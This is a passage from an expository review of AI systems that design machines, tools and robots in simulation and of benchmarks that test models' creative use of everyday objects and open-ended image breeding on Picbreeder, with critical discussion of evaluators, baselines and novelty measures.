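The training also made the designs more alike. The model mostly improved one kind of machine and rarely found a different one. Zhang and colleagues counted the parts they would have to add, remove or replace to turn one catapult into another. In a run without Gemini's examples, the average fell from 10.9 early in training to 2.4 at the end. The average for catapults that Besiege players had shared online was 15.7.

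### A tool and a motion together

In VLMgineer, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro designs a tool for a robot arm and decides how the arm should move it. *VLMgineer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, July 2025) introduces 12 simulated tasks that are hard or impossible with the arm's ordinary two-finger gripper, such as pulling the middle book out of a row of five without moving the others. Another task, in which a cube is stuck inside a pipe, was inspired by New Caledonian crows, which use tools to get objects out of tight spaces.

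The method works in rounds:

1. The VLM receives the program code of the simulated scene, a picture of it and a short description of the task.
2. It proposes tools made only of rectangular boxes, written in a standard file format for robots. For each tool, it also writes several motions, each a list of positions and angles for the arm, with a command to open or close the gripper where the tool uses it.
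3. The simulator runs every pair of tool and motion and gives it a reward between 0 and 1. In the book task, the reward rises as the middle book comes out and falls if the others move.
4. The program keeps the five best pairs, provided that their rewards pass a threshold.
5. The VLM receives these tools and writes new ones. It either changes one thing about a tool, such as the length of a box (a mutation), or combines parts of two tools (a crossover). It then writes new motions, and the cycle repeats.

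Ordinary evolutionary search also uses mutation and crossover, but it applies them blindly, whereas the VLM here chooses changes that it predicts will help. In most tasks, 20 copies of the VLM each proposed ten tools with ten motions per tool, giving 2,000 tool-motion pairs per round. A full run of three rounds produced 6,000 pairs and took about half an hour.

The early scoop for gathering small balls had no cover, and the balls bounced out. Later versions had side walls and a strip across the top. To fetch a cube that was out of reach, the VLM designed a kind of cage that closes around the cube and drags it back. For a hockey task, it made a long bent bar that needs only a small push to put the puck in the goal.

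### How the tools compare with people's

Gao and colleagues report that VLMgineer's results were 64.7% better on average than those of tools that people specified, and 24.3% better than those of existing tools from RLBench, a public set of robot tasks.

The three participants were a robotics student, a student who researches language models and an undergraduate with no research experience. Each had five minutes per task to describe a tool and its use in writing. The VLM then turned the description into five tools with ten motions each, and the person's score came from the best of the 50 pairs. Participants could not see a result and try again, while VLMgineer usually tried 6,000 pairs and revised its designs twice. The comparison therefore shows that the full system beats a quick written suggestion, but not that the VLM is a better toolmaker than a person.

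The RLBench tools were everyday objects such as a stick, a hockey stick and a spatula. Gao and colleagues point out that these were not designed to maximize reward on the tasks. A cage built to fetch one particular cube should work better than a plain stick.

Gao and colleagues instructed the VLM to make each part weigh no more than a few grams, even if that was unrealistic, because this helped the software that controls the arm. The low weight also gave the simulated tools an advantage over real ones, especially long designs such as a bent bar. All tests were in simulation, which Gao and colleagues name as a limitation.

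### Current models and real robots

Both studies mainly used models from 2025. A close successor, *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, November 2026), tested the current models Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent designs a small robot from about 3,000 snap-together parts of 132 types and writes the timed program that runs its motors. The robot has to cross one of ten obstacles, such as a wall, a gap or a rope, each with three levels of difficulty. The agents can view pictures and videos of their simulated robots.

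Each agent gets 30 simulations per obstacle. If it fails, it gets 30 more and may design a part for a 3D printer. Counting both stages, the four agents passed 98% of the tasks at the easiest level, 70% at the middle level and 48% at the hardest.

Nehme and colleagues then built 135 robots by hand, which took about 240 hours. Fifteen designs passed in a simulator based on public data about the parts, but none of them crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped and joints pulled apart. One kind of pin held less than a fifth of the load assumed in the simulator.

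Opus 5.5 then asked for measurements of the parts, compared videos of the real runs with the simulation, and corrected the simulator. After that, 66% of the robots that passed in simulation also crossed the real obstacle. At the two easier levels, 73% did, and this rose to 93% after the agents watched videos of their failures and redesigned the robots.

In one case, a robot with spoked wheels crossed a row of bumps in simulation, but on the real course its wheels spun against a ridge. Opus 5.5 lowered the friction in its simulator until the simulated robot failed the same way. It then switched to whegs (wheels with legs in place of a rim), and the new robot got across. The catapult's reviser did not check its diagnosis this way.

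### What limits a search

All these systems search for designs. A generator proposes them, a representation determines which designs can be expressed, and an evaluator identifies which are good. Each part limits what the search can find.

In BesiegeField, VLMgineer and RoboBuilder, a model proposes the designs that its training makes likely. Running the search for longer helps only if the model keeps proposing different ideas. Gemini's best catapult scored 18.2 after both five and ten rounds of tree search. Zhang and colleagues observed that the agents mostly kept adjusting their first mechanism, while people often started again with another one.

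A model's idea may also narrow what people consider. About half of the volunteers in the Besiege study received a plan without knowing that Gemini had written it. They mentioned an average of 1.55 kinds of machine, compared with 2.18 for those who started without one. This is only weak evidence that they thought of fewer, because people who already have a plan may have less reason to talk about others.

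The representation can exclude a good design before the search begins. VLMgineer's tools consist of rigid boxes, so it can't propose a net or a piece of string. BesiegeField fixes when the motors start, which rules out a catapult whose operator times the release. A representation can also make a possible design very hard to write, as the coordinates did for o3.

An evaluator can accidentally count unintended designs as successes. BesiegeField needed its wall and three-metre rule because carrying or rolling the boulder would otherwise have earned points. The first RoboBuilder simulator passed 15 robots that could not do the job. A search that relies on a faulty evaluator will find designs that exploit the fault, and a stronger generator may find them sooner. These three systems also need a score that measures progress toward a goal, which a search without a goal, like Picbreeder, does not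 have.

### Dividing the credit

A system's invention might be due to the model or to the loop of trials around it. This resembles the argument over harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, but here an experimenter can remove either part and measure how well the other performs alone.

Suppose that a single proposed design works with probability p. Then the chance that at least one of N independent designs works is

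1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If one in ten of a model's designs works, 30 trials have a 96% chance of producing at least one that works. If one in 10,000 of a random program's designs works, 30 trials have a 0.3% chance, and the program would need about 32,000 trials to match the model. Even a weak generator can therefore look inventive with enough trials, and a comparison means little unless both sides have the same number. If the model learns from each failure, the trials are not independent, and the feedback loop's contribution is the rise in the chance of success per trial as the search goes on.

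BesiegeField comes closest to taking the parts away one at a time. The table shows the Throwing scores.

| Who proposes designs | What happens after a simulation | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no simulation, first designs only | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | it sees only the score, and tree search selects | 9.7 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | it sees the details, and any valid revision goes forward | 15.0 | 20.5 |
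| Gemini 2.5 Pro | it sees the details, and tree search selects | 15.7 | 18.2 |
| A program that picks parts and edits at random | the program keeps the best | 0.9 | 4.6 |

Details about what moved and what broke raised Gemini's average by about six points over giving it only the score. Choosing the best revisions added less than one point over keeping whichever valid revision came next. But o3 did better with only the score than with full details. Because each average covers so few machines, the safest conclusion is that the model and the feedback both mattered, and that the benefit of the tree search is still unproven.

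The random program is a weak baseline because it had at most eight candidate machines per stage. Even so, its best first attempt at a catapult scored 5.7, compared with 2.7 for Codex 5.5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that random search stays below the models' starting scores, but on this task that is true only of Gemini, not Codex.

Gao and colleagues found that VLMgineer scored lower without the evolutionary rounds, but that version stopped after the first round and so had fewer trials. They could have separated the benefit of evolution from the benefit of more attempts by having the VLM propose all 6,000 pairs without seeing any results. They also never ran the search without a VLM, for instance by changing boxes at random.

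RoboBuilder has the best evidence that the model deserves credit for the results. Random search and a genetic algorithm, which breeds new designs from the best earlier ones, had the same parts, simulator and number of simulations as the agents, but passed no tasks. With ten times as many simulations, they passed at most 20% of the easiest tasks. They kept building vehicles with wheels or tracks, while the agents built legged walkers and robots that hang from the rope. Nehme and colleagues matched the number of simulations but not the computation, and the agents used far more computation per simulation. Matching the number of trials is fairer when a real test takes nearly two hours.

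The loop was also essential. A single answer from a model, without simulation, passed almost nothing. Yet the strongest agent passed with its first idea in more than half of its runs. These results suggest that the model usually supplied the right kind of machine at the start, and the loop turned it into one that worked. A direct test would be to have a program make random adjustments to the model's first design, using the same number of simulations. If the program did as well as the agent, the model's contribution would be the initial idea, not the repairs. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues tried this.

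The agents' correct first ideas may not have been new. Nehme and colleagues describe the agents as inventing whegs, cable cars and walkers, and they measure novelty by how far a robot differs from those that the search baselines built. This measure shows that the robots are unlike randomly assembled vehicles, but engineers built all three kinds of machine long before these models existed. Nehme and colleagues also suggest that built-in engineering knowledge is the agents' main advantage. An agent that fits a known mechanism to an unfamiliar obstacle, using a fixed set of parts, has produced a working design that the task did not supply, but the principle behind the design almost certainly came from training.

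Comparing the designs with machines that people have already published would be a better test of novelty. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety within a group of 20 catapults from the players' website and within groups of 20 from each of three models. The catapults from Gemini and o3 varied in shape about as much as the players' did, but less in how the parts were connected. These measurements don't show whether any model's catapult resembled one that a player had already built.

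## Using everyday objects in unusual ways

BesiegeField and VLMgineer build new machines and tools and test them in simulation. Often, though, an object already in the room will do, if somebody notices that it can. For example, a person who has to carry water without a glass, and has only a plate, a fork and a swimming cap, can turn the cap upside down and use it as a waterproof bag, although it is made to be worn on the head. People usually keep plates near glasses, but water runs off a plate.

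An affordance is something that an object's shape, material and condition let somebody do with it. For example, a cap can carry water if it is waterproof and stretches into a pouch. Functional fixedness is the habit of seeing an object only in its usual use, which hides such possibilities. To overcome it when a glass is missing, the solver has to work out which properties of the glass matter (it holds liquid) and which don't (it is stiff and transparent), then look for the ones that matter in other objects.

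Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, gave this task to two OpenAI models. GPT-4o chose the cap in all ten of its answers, and GPT-3.5 chose it in one of ten. In one explanation, GPT-3.5 ruled out the cap because it is designed to keep water out, but the same property would also keep water in.

### From MacGyver to the teapot

Tian, Ravichander and colleagues collected 1,683 written problems of this kind for *MacGyver* (2023). People checked that each one calls for an unusual use of an object. In one problem, the solver must remove debris from the bottom of a deep pool with a short skimmer, a broken pool noodle, leaking goggles and long tongs. A tempting answer is to grip the skimmer with the tongs and reach down with both.

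*EscapeBench* (2024), by Qian, Han and colleagues, tests the skill in text-based escape-room games, where the player also has to find out what needs doing. Each of its 36 settings has three versions, which share a solution but differ in how clearly they describe things and how much feedback they give. In early case studies, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 struggled especially with unstated goals. *VisEscape* (2025), by Lim, Kim and colleagues, builds escape rooms out of pictures.

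The most influential comparison with people is a smaller study, *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023). It asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass, choosing from a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom and a stove. As a control, it also asked which object goes best with a compass; the expected answer is the ruler. The table gives the percentage of expected answers across all such problems.

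| Who answered | Choosing a substitute tool | Choosing what goes best with the usual tool |
|---|---|---|
| 30 adults | 95.7 | 84.9 |
| 42 children aged 3 to 7 | 85.2 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4 | 75.9 | 83.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.9 | 73.1 |
| Claude (2023) | 58.2 | 69.9 |

GPT-4 identified which objects belong together about as well as people did, but it was worse at choosing an object to use as a substitute. Yiu and colleagues argue that language models are best understood as a cultural technology, like print or libraries, that passes on what people have already discovered. On this view, finding a new use for a teapot requires causal knowledge that a model may not get from text.

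Gjerde and colleagues point out that the adults beat the children by 10.5 points and the children beat GPT-4 by only 9.3, yet nobody concludes that children can't innovate. They wrote 20 new problems and added a second decoy to each, so a random guess is right one time in four. They also made a version with nine options and another that showed the four options as pictures. They tested 296 British adults, about a hundred on each version. The table shows the percentage correct.

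| Who answered | Four options in words | Nine options in words | Four options as pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2 | 79.1 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 71.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o, told to assess each option first | 86.0 | not tested | 83.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3 | 65.3 | 47.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told to assess each option first | 81.0 | not tested | 59.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 35.3 | not tested |

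GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did about as well as people when the prompt made it consider every option. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved three-quarters of the problems when the objects were given in words, but its score fell 28 points when it had to recognise the same objects in pictures.

In the first round of the study, both GPT models failed one problem, which was to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. The correct answer was a ruler, which 80% of people chose. The models tended to choose a peeler, and their responses rejected the ruler because it isn't sharp. Gjerde and colleagues suspect that without ever having cut a cucumber, it is hard to learn how little sharpness is needed.

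The scores are weaker evidence of invention than they look. The combinations of objects were new, but the researchers acknowledge that the models were probably trained on plenty of text about using familiar things in unfamiliar ways. The multiple-choice format also removes the most inventive step, because the solver never has to think of the swimming cap.

### Building 14,000 problems backwards

*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) requires the solver to choose the right object, name the part that does the job, and explain how to use it. When the solver uses a key to open a taped box, for example, the useful part is the thin, toothed edge.

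They started from a catalogue of uses and worked back to the problems:

1. GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, split 3,816 household objects into 26,238 parts and described each part. Some attributes are fixed, such as material and stiffness. Others can change, such as whether the part is wet or full.
2. From these attributes, it derived 157,427 uses, each with its conditions. Glass can cut, for instance, if somebody breaks it first and the thing to be cut is softer than glass. An empty vacuum-cleaner bag can store things, while a full one can serve as a cushion.
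3. For each task, the program picked one use and had the model write a short first-person story in which somebody needs it, without naming it.
4. A language model compared the chosen part with the object's other parts and with the other objects in the scene. It judged how accessible, safe, acceptable and ordinary each alternative was. If another part of the same object was better, the program dropped the chosen use, and if another object was better, it left that object out.
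5. The program added distractors, which are objects that do the job worse or not at all. A task has 3, 6, 9 or 12 of them.

Each model reads the story and a description of every part of every object. Ten models did the full set of about 14,000 tasks. On average, they named the right object 51.5% of the time, but the right object and part only 19.1% of the time. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, did best at naming both, with 25.9%. GPT-5.2 scored 18.2%, although it had written the tasks.

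These scores are low but far above chance. If the four task sizes are equally common, random guessing would pick the right object about 14% of the time. Since an object has about seven parts, it would pick both the right object and the right part about 2% of the time.

More distractors made the tasks harder, but tasks whose distractors could almost do the job were easier than tasks with unrelated ones. Qian and colleagues suggest that the near-misses hint at the answer. For example, a solver who sees a knife-like letter opener and a thin metal lid can guess that the answer involves an edge. If they are right, some of the solvers' success is due to the choice of distractors.

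Models also did better when the intended use was common. They scored lowest on uses with few similar uses in the catalogue and on uses rated unnatural there. We would expect this pattern from a solver that draws on familiar household tricks, though an odd use is also more likely to be a bad idea.

In a variant with a tenth of the tasks, the model saw only the objects' names and had to request descriptions one at a time. GPT-5.2's score fell from 14.2% to 8.3%, and Qwen3-32B's from 24.9% to 7.0%. Both answered after fewer than three turns on average. When GPT-5.2 got both object and part wrong, it had requested the right object's description in only 8.3% of cases. Even among its correct answers, the figure was 29.8%, so it usually found the solution from the names alone. The models in RoboQuest also explored too little, leaving drawers and unfamiliar containers unopened.

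### Looking before answering

In *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), the same group then turned to pictures. They first ran a small test on 100 MacGyver problems, using scenes drawn by an image model. GPT-4.1-mini answered each problem twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that made it list the tools, split them into parts, infer their properties and check the constraints. GPT-5.2 compared the two answers and judged the structured ones more creative, but they were hardly more often correct.

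The CreativityBench study includes nearly the same test, with the same two models and 100 MacGyver problems, but in text only. There the structured prompt made the answers slightly more feasible (3.52 out of 5 instead of 3.44) but less creative. Presenting the tools in text instead of a picture apparently reversed the prompt's effect on judged creativity, unless noise in the judging caused the difference.

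Their main test, MM-CreativityBench, has 333 tasks from the same catalogue. The model sees a generated picture of a room and can request a close-up of an object, then of one of its parts, before answering. A short text supplies any attribute that a close-up might leave unclear. The model keeps only the picture of the room and the latest view.

GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, named the right object in 43.5% of tasks and both the right object and part in 19.2%. Qwen3-VL-32B did best of the eight untrained models, naming both in 24.0%. That gap is only 16 tasks and could be chance, but the two models clearly failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 mostly searched too little. It inspected 1.7 objects per task on average, and when it chose the wrong object, it had inspected the right one only 22% of the time. Qwen3-VL-32B inspected 4.8 objects per task but made poor use of what it saw. When it chose the wrong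 object, it had already inspected the right one 75% of the time.

Training can change both habits. Qian and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on 868 tasks that share no scenes or objects with the test. The models first learned to imitate worked examples of inspecting the promising parts one after another. They then went through preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two replies to the same situation. The worse replies were fluent but wrong, for instance because they gave a part a property it doesn't have.

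| Model | Untrained (%) | After imitation (%) | After imitation and preference training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | 15.6 | 20.4 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 19.2 | 27.3 | 39.3 |

After training, the smaller model also needed fewer turns per task, down from 18.9 to 6.2. In one task, damp hair and soap block the narrow overflow slot of a sink. Before training, both models chose a blade to clear it. After training, the smaller one inspected a razor but kept looking and chose the plastic guard comb of a beard trimmer, whose teeth fit the slot and won't cut anyone.

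A gain of 20 to 26 points is too large to be luck. But the training and test tasks come from the same catalogue, so the models may have learned what kind of answer its makers prefer as well as how objects behave. Tasks from another source, such as MacGyver, would help separate these two effects. Neither study tested the stronger models that came out later in 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

### An answer that reads well

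The text of the pool problem doesn't show whether tongs would hold a skimmer against the drag of the water, or whether the two together would reach the bottom. The judge has to imagine it, and in these studies the judge is often another language model.

*Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested such a judge by comparing GPT-4o's ratings of answers to MacGyver problems with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.62, so either set of ratings accounts for about 38% of the variation in the other. That makes the model's ratings useful for comparing large groups of answers but a poor guide to whether one particular idea would work. The people also judged the answers by reading them, so the correlation measures agreement between readers, not how well either predicts what would work in practice.

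Padmakumar and colleagues also tried to measure whether an answer is new. They used small models with public training data and counted the share of short word sequences in an answer that never occur in that data. They combined this originality O with the judged quality Q, both between 0 and 1:

novelty = 2 × Q × O / (Q + O)

An answer must be both good and original to score well. One with a quality of 0.9 and an originality of 0.1 scores only 0.18. On MacGyver, the models scored below the dataset's reference solutions, mainly because their answers were of lower quality. But the formula measures originality by wording, so it counts an old trick as original if the phrasing is new and gives a low originality score to a new trick described in stock phrases. The score therefore can't establish invention in the strict sense, which requires an idea that the training data didn't supply.

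CreativityBench avoids some of this trouble, because a program can check whether a model named the right object and part. But the result then depends on the answer key, which language models wrote and verified. Ten people with a science or engineering background tried 100 of the tasks and matched the key only 14.6% of the time, below the models' average. Qian and colleagues attribute the low score to the effort of keeping so many written attributes in mind, which is plausible. When the same people reviewed the key's answers, they rated them 3.58 out of 5 for persuasiveness, which is positive but doesn't show that the alternatives were wrong.

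The study's own feasibility ratings give a stronger reason for doubt. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rated how feasible each proposed action was from 1 to 5, whether or not the tool matched the answer key.

| Model | Matched the key (%) | Feasibility when it matched | Feasibility when it chose another object |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2 | 4.39 | 4.30 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 16.9 | 4.26 | 4.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.7 | 3.67 | 3.61 |
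| Qwen3-32B | 25.9 | 3.23 | 2.69 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.5 | 3.48 | 2.16 |

For the three commercial models in the table, "wrong" answers were rated about as feasible as right ones, and GPT-5 Mini's were rated more feasible. Either the answer key excludes many workable ideas, or the grader gives high ratings to confident descriptions of things that wouldn't work. In a direct comparison, the grader preferred the key's answer more than 95% of the time, but it was also shown the key's written justification. The ratings also weaken the claim that Qwen3-32B is better than GPT-5.2 at finding unusual uses, because Qwen3-32B agreed with the key more often but the grader rated its proposals lower.

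In one MM-CreativityBench test task, a metal towel hook is denting a painted wall, and the solver needs something small to put behind it. The listed answer is the rubber end pad of a shower-curtain rod. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model chose a towel, which Qian and colleagues treat as a failure because a towel can bunch up or slip. It might, but a folded towel might also protect the wall well, and a shower rod without its pad may no longer stay up.

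### Trying it on the wall

A tester could press the hook against a piece of painted plasterboard, once with the pad and once with the towel, and look for a dent. This test would give no credit for good prose and would accept any solution that works, so a benchmark would no longer need a single right answer. A model could also get feedback on a failed idea and try again, which none of the scores above allow.

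None of these studies reports such a check with real objects or in a physics simulator. EscapeBench's game responds to the player, but people decided beforehand which uses of objects it would accept. An image model drew MM-CreativityBench's pictures from the catalogue's descriptions, so the pictures can't reveal an error in a description, as a real shower rod could. Qian and colleagues say that generated images don't replace real-world tests, and Gjerde and colleagues call for tests in which models handle real or simulated objects.

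The tool-design systems show that simulated tests are practical for rigid parts. Cloth, soap and damp hair are much harder to simulate, and the first robots from RoboBuilder passed in simulation but failed on the real course. For household problems, testing with real objects may be easier. A few people could use ordinary household objects to try the cases where a strong model and the answer key disagree, and count how often the model's idea works. That count would show how much of the 80% failure rate comes from model errors and how much from errors in the answer key.

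## Picbreeder, a search with no goal

Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2007 to about 2016, showed users small computer-generated pictures, let them click the ones they liked, and bred new pictures from their choices. Unlike household problems, which each come with a job such as clearing a sink's overflow, it gave users no goal. The results included faces, butterflies, cars and a now famous skull, none of which anyone had asked for. Researchers therefore treat Picbreeder as the standard example of open-ended search, and it offers a way to test whether a VLM can find something good without knowing what it is looking for.

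Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) built Picbreeder, a site where a small neural network draws each picture one pixel at a time. The network takes in the pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a hue, a saturation and a brightness. Its nodes compute simple functions that build regular patterns. A node that computes e^(−x²), for example, returns 0.78 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so anything that later nodes draw from it alone is symmetric left to right. A sine function produces stripes. But randomly generated networks of this kind produce tidy patterns that don't look like anything in particular.

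A user saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents. The program copied the parents' networks with small random changes and occasionally added a node or a connection, so the networks could grow more complex. Users could publish pictures they liked, and anyone else could then branch a published picture, continuing to breed from where the first user had stopped.

Branching let the pictures become complicated. A published picture took its publisher an average of 20 generations, but its whole ancestry ran to 151, and 88% of the pictures descended from somebody else's or from an earlier one by the same user. Most top-rated pictures did not have a top-rated parent, so a site that kept only top-rated pictures would have lost the parents of most later ones. In his slides *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley, one of the site's creators, counts almost 10,000 pictures and over 1,000 users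 after seven years.

### Trying to breed the skull on purpose

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether Picbreeder's software, which had produced a skull by accident, could also produce pictures on request. They chose six pictures that already existed on the site as targets. They kept the software but replaced the user with a program that favoured whichever pictures looked most like the target.

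The program compared the brightness of each pixel, and the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels, with the target. For each such feature, c in the new picture and t in the target, it computed a difference

d = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|)

and gave the picture a score of 1 minus the square of the average d. A run succeeded if some picture scored above 0.75, which requires an average d below 0.5. Each run had 150 pictures per generation instead of 15 and lasted up to 30,000 generations. Woolley and Stanley made 20 runs for each target.

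| Target | Generations it took on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs | Connections in the original network | Average connections in the new networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | | 12 | |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | | 75 | |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | | 57 | |

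The skull's line of descent on Picbreeder took 74 generations of 15 pictures each, or 1,110 in total, while each failed run examined 4.5 million. The scoring itself worked, since 19 of 20 runs succeeded when the program started with the right wiring for the simplest picture and only had to tune the strengths of its five connections.

Woolley and Stanley attribute the failures to the skull's ancestors, which looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users kept these pictures because they liked them as they were. A program that rewards likeness to a skull discards a dish, and a more accurate measure of likeness would discard it even more reliably. The eye's early ancestors on Picbreeder also looked nothing like an eye. In the one successful run, the intermediate pictures did look like the target, but the run took 400 times as many generations as the eye took on Picbreeder.

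For the two easiest pictures, even successful runs produced networks with several times as many connections as the originals. A search that rewards each small step towards the target tends to patch the picture one piece at a time, and each patch adds connections.

Browsing still isn't a good way to get a skull. Users found the skull once among thousands of pictures, and Woolley and Stanley say that breeding it again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. Their comparison counts whatever users happened to find as a success, while the program succeeds only if it produces one picture chosen in advance. They accept this and argue that a search like Picbreeder should be judged by whether it keeps producing interesting things. The experiment also tested only one way of aiming at a target. Later researchers did better by keeping a varied collection of pictures during the search,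 and an ordinary training method for neural networks can copy the skull almost perfectly.

### Putting a model in the user's place

If the users' judgement was the important ingredient, the obvious experiment is to replace the users. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, did this in May 2026. (Sam Earle also led the work on PuzzleJAX.) They rebuilt the site's software and had VLM agents make the choices. One session goes as follows:

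1. Branch. The agent sees 100 pictures from the shared archive and picks one to continue, or starts from random networks. The 100 consist of 20 top-rated pictures, 20 of the best new ones, 20 of those that agents have branched most often, 20 of the latest and 20 random ones.
2. Breed. The agent sees 15 pictures and picks one or more parents. The program produces the next 15, which include exact copies of the parents. The agent can also switch colour on or off and set how strongly the networks change.
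3. Repeat. Breeding goes on for 20 generations.
4. Publish. The agent picks one picture for the archive and gives it a title.
5. Rate. After every five publications, once the archive holds at least 100 pictures, a fresh copy of the model scores a sample of them from 1 to 5.

A standard run has 2,000 sessions, with ten agents working at once, and produces an archive of 2,000 pictures. Earle and colleagues repeated each setting six times and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, unless they say otherwise. In early trials, the agents could publish whenever they wanted, and they did so almost immediately, often with a small variation on an existing picture. Sessions in the standard run last a fixed 20 generations, close to the human average of 22.

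The search was not quite free of goals, however. The agents' instructions include the sentence "Your goal is to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects." Picbreeder's users had no such instruction. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a summary by Sakana AI, the Tokyo company where part of the work took place, describes the agents as having no target image and no explicit definition of progress. They did have no target image, but the claim about progress is doubtful, because an agent that follows the instruction will count a recognisable car as progress and an odd, promising blob as a failure. Earle and colleagues don't report a run without that sentence, so the size of its effect on the agents' behaviour is unknown.

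### Four ways to measure an archive

Three of the four measures that Earle and colleagues use to compare archives rely on embedding models, which turn a picture or a text into a list of numbers so that similar things get similar lists.

- Semantic Recall uses a list of 1,824 nouns for things that a picture could show. For each noun, it finds the picture in the archive that fits it best.
- Visual Coverage measures how widely the pictures are spread.
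- Semantic Coverage does the same for captions. Gemini 2.5 Pro describes each picture in a sentence, and the measure captures how widely the sentences are spread.
- Tree Balance describes the family tree of the published pictures.

A higher Semantic Recall score is better and means that the archive contains better pictures of more of the nouns. The paper defines the measure as a sum of distances between nouns and pictures, which would make low values good, but high values are better in its table, where people are at the top and random choices at the bottom. The definition also doesn't fit the size of the scores. People scored 0.089, and a sum of 1,824 distances could be that small only if the average distance were about 0.00005. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), an interactive page by the same researchers, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, calls the measure an average distance, which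 would explain the size of the scores but not why higher ones are better. The values fit an average closeness, and the paper's appendix describes the measure that way when it introduces a related one.

Both coverage measures are covering radii. The program picks k representative pictures, starting with a random one and repeatedly adding the picture farthest from those already picked. The score is the smallest radius at which equal circles around the representatives contain every picture.

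Suppose that k is 2 and the archive has four pictures on a line, at 0, 1, 2 and 10. The program starts with the picture at 0 as its first representative and adds the farthest picture, at 10, as its second. Of the remaining pictures, the one at 2 is farthest from its nearest representative, so the radius is 2. Adding 500 near copies of the picture at 1 leaves the radius at 2. But adding a single picture at 20 raises it to 10, because the representatives are now 0 and 20, and the picture at 10 is 10 away from both.

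The example shows that the radius doesn't measure how much of an archive consists of copies, and that odd pictures can increase it whether or not they depict anything. Both properties matter for Earle and colleagues' results, although they use k = 100.

Tree Balance is the J¹ index, which biologists use for evolutionary trees. At each picture with several children, it measures how evenly the picture's descendants divide among them, and it averages this over the tree. For a picture with two children, the measure is H(p) from the lockbox calculation, where p is one child's share of the descendants. It is 1 if each child has half of them and 0.08 if one child has 99%.

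### Randomness, memory and personality

Earle and colleagues changed one thing at a time. The table shows the averages for some of their settings. The random baseline made every choice by chance, including what to branch and what to publish.

| Setting | Semantic Recall | Visual Coverage | Semantic Coverage | Tree Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on Picbreeder | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
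| Random baseline | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Default agents | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| 25% of breeding choices random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| 75% of breeding choices random | 0.084 | 0.639 | 0.706 | 0.303 |
| All breeding choices random | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.275 |
| No memory of earlier turns | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Memory of 10 turns | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
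| Memory of the whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

The gap between random choices and people gives a useful scale for the agents' scores. On Semantic Recall, the default agents closed 78% of that gap. On Visual Coverage they closed 3%, and on Semantic Coverage about 10%, which is within the noise between repeats. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro made recognisable things nearly as well as people did, but its archive was hardly more varied than one filled at random. Part of the reason is that random choices produce plenty of variety, most of it meaningless, and the coverage measures count it.

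Replacing a quarter of the agents' breeding choices with random ones raised both coverage scores by more than the noise and left Semantic Recall unchanged. Without random choices, archives filled up with dozens of trivial variations on a fox or a fishbone. False feedback helped GPT-4o with the lockbox in a similar way, by interrupting its loops. As with the lockbox, the help had a limit: more random choices made the pictures blurrier and harder to recognise, and the agents still branched from the same favourites.

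By default, an agent saw the current turn and the one before. With no memory, agents published the same picture over and over, and Semantic Coverage fell well below the random baseline. But more memory did not steadily help. With ten turns of memory, Semantic Recall also fell to about the random level, and several runs converged on soda cans seen from above. In a run that *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* replays, all the top-rated pictures end up being can lids with a perfect rating of 5, under titles such as "Aluminum Can Top" and "Photorealistic Can Top".

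The archive's design helps explain this. Copies of one model both breed and rate the pictures, so they favour the same kinds of picture. Each new agent picks from a sample of 100 pictures, 60 of which are included for their high ratings or many branches. A picture of a can lid that the model rates highly therefore gets more children, which the model also rates highly. The original site had the same lists of favourites, but different people filled them.

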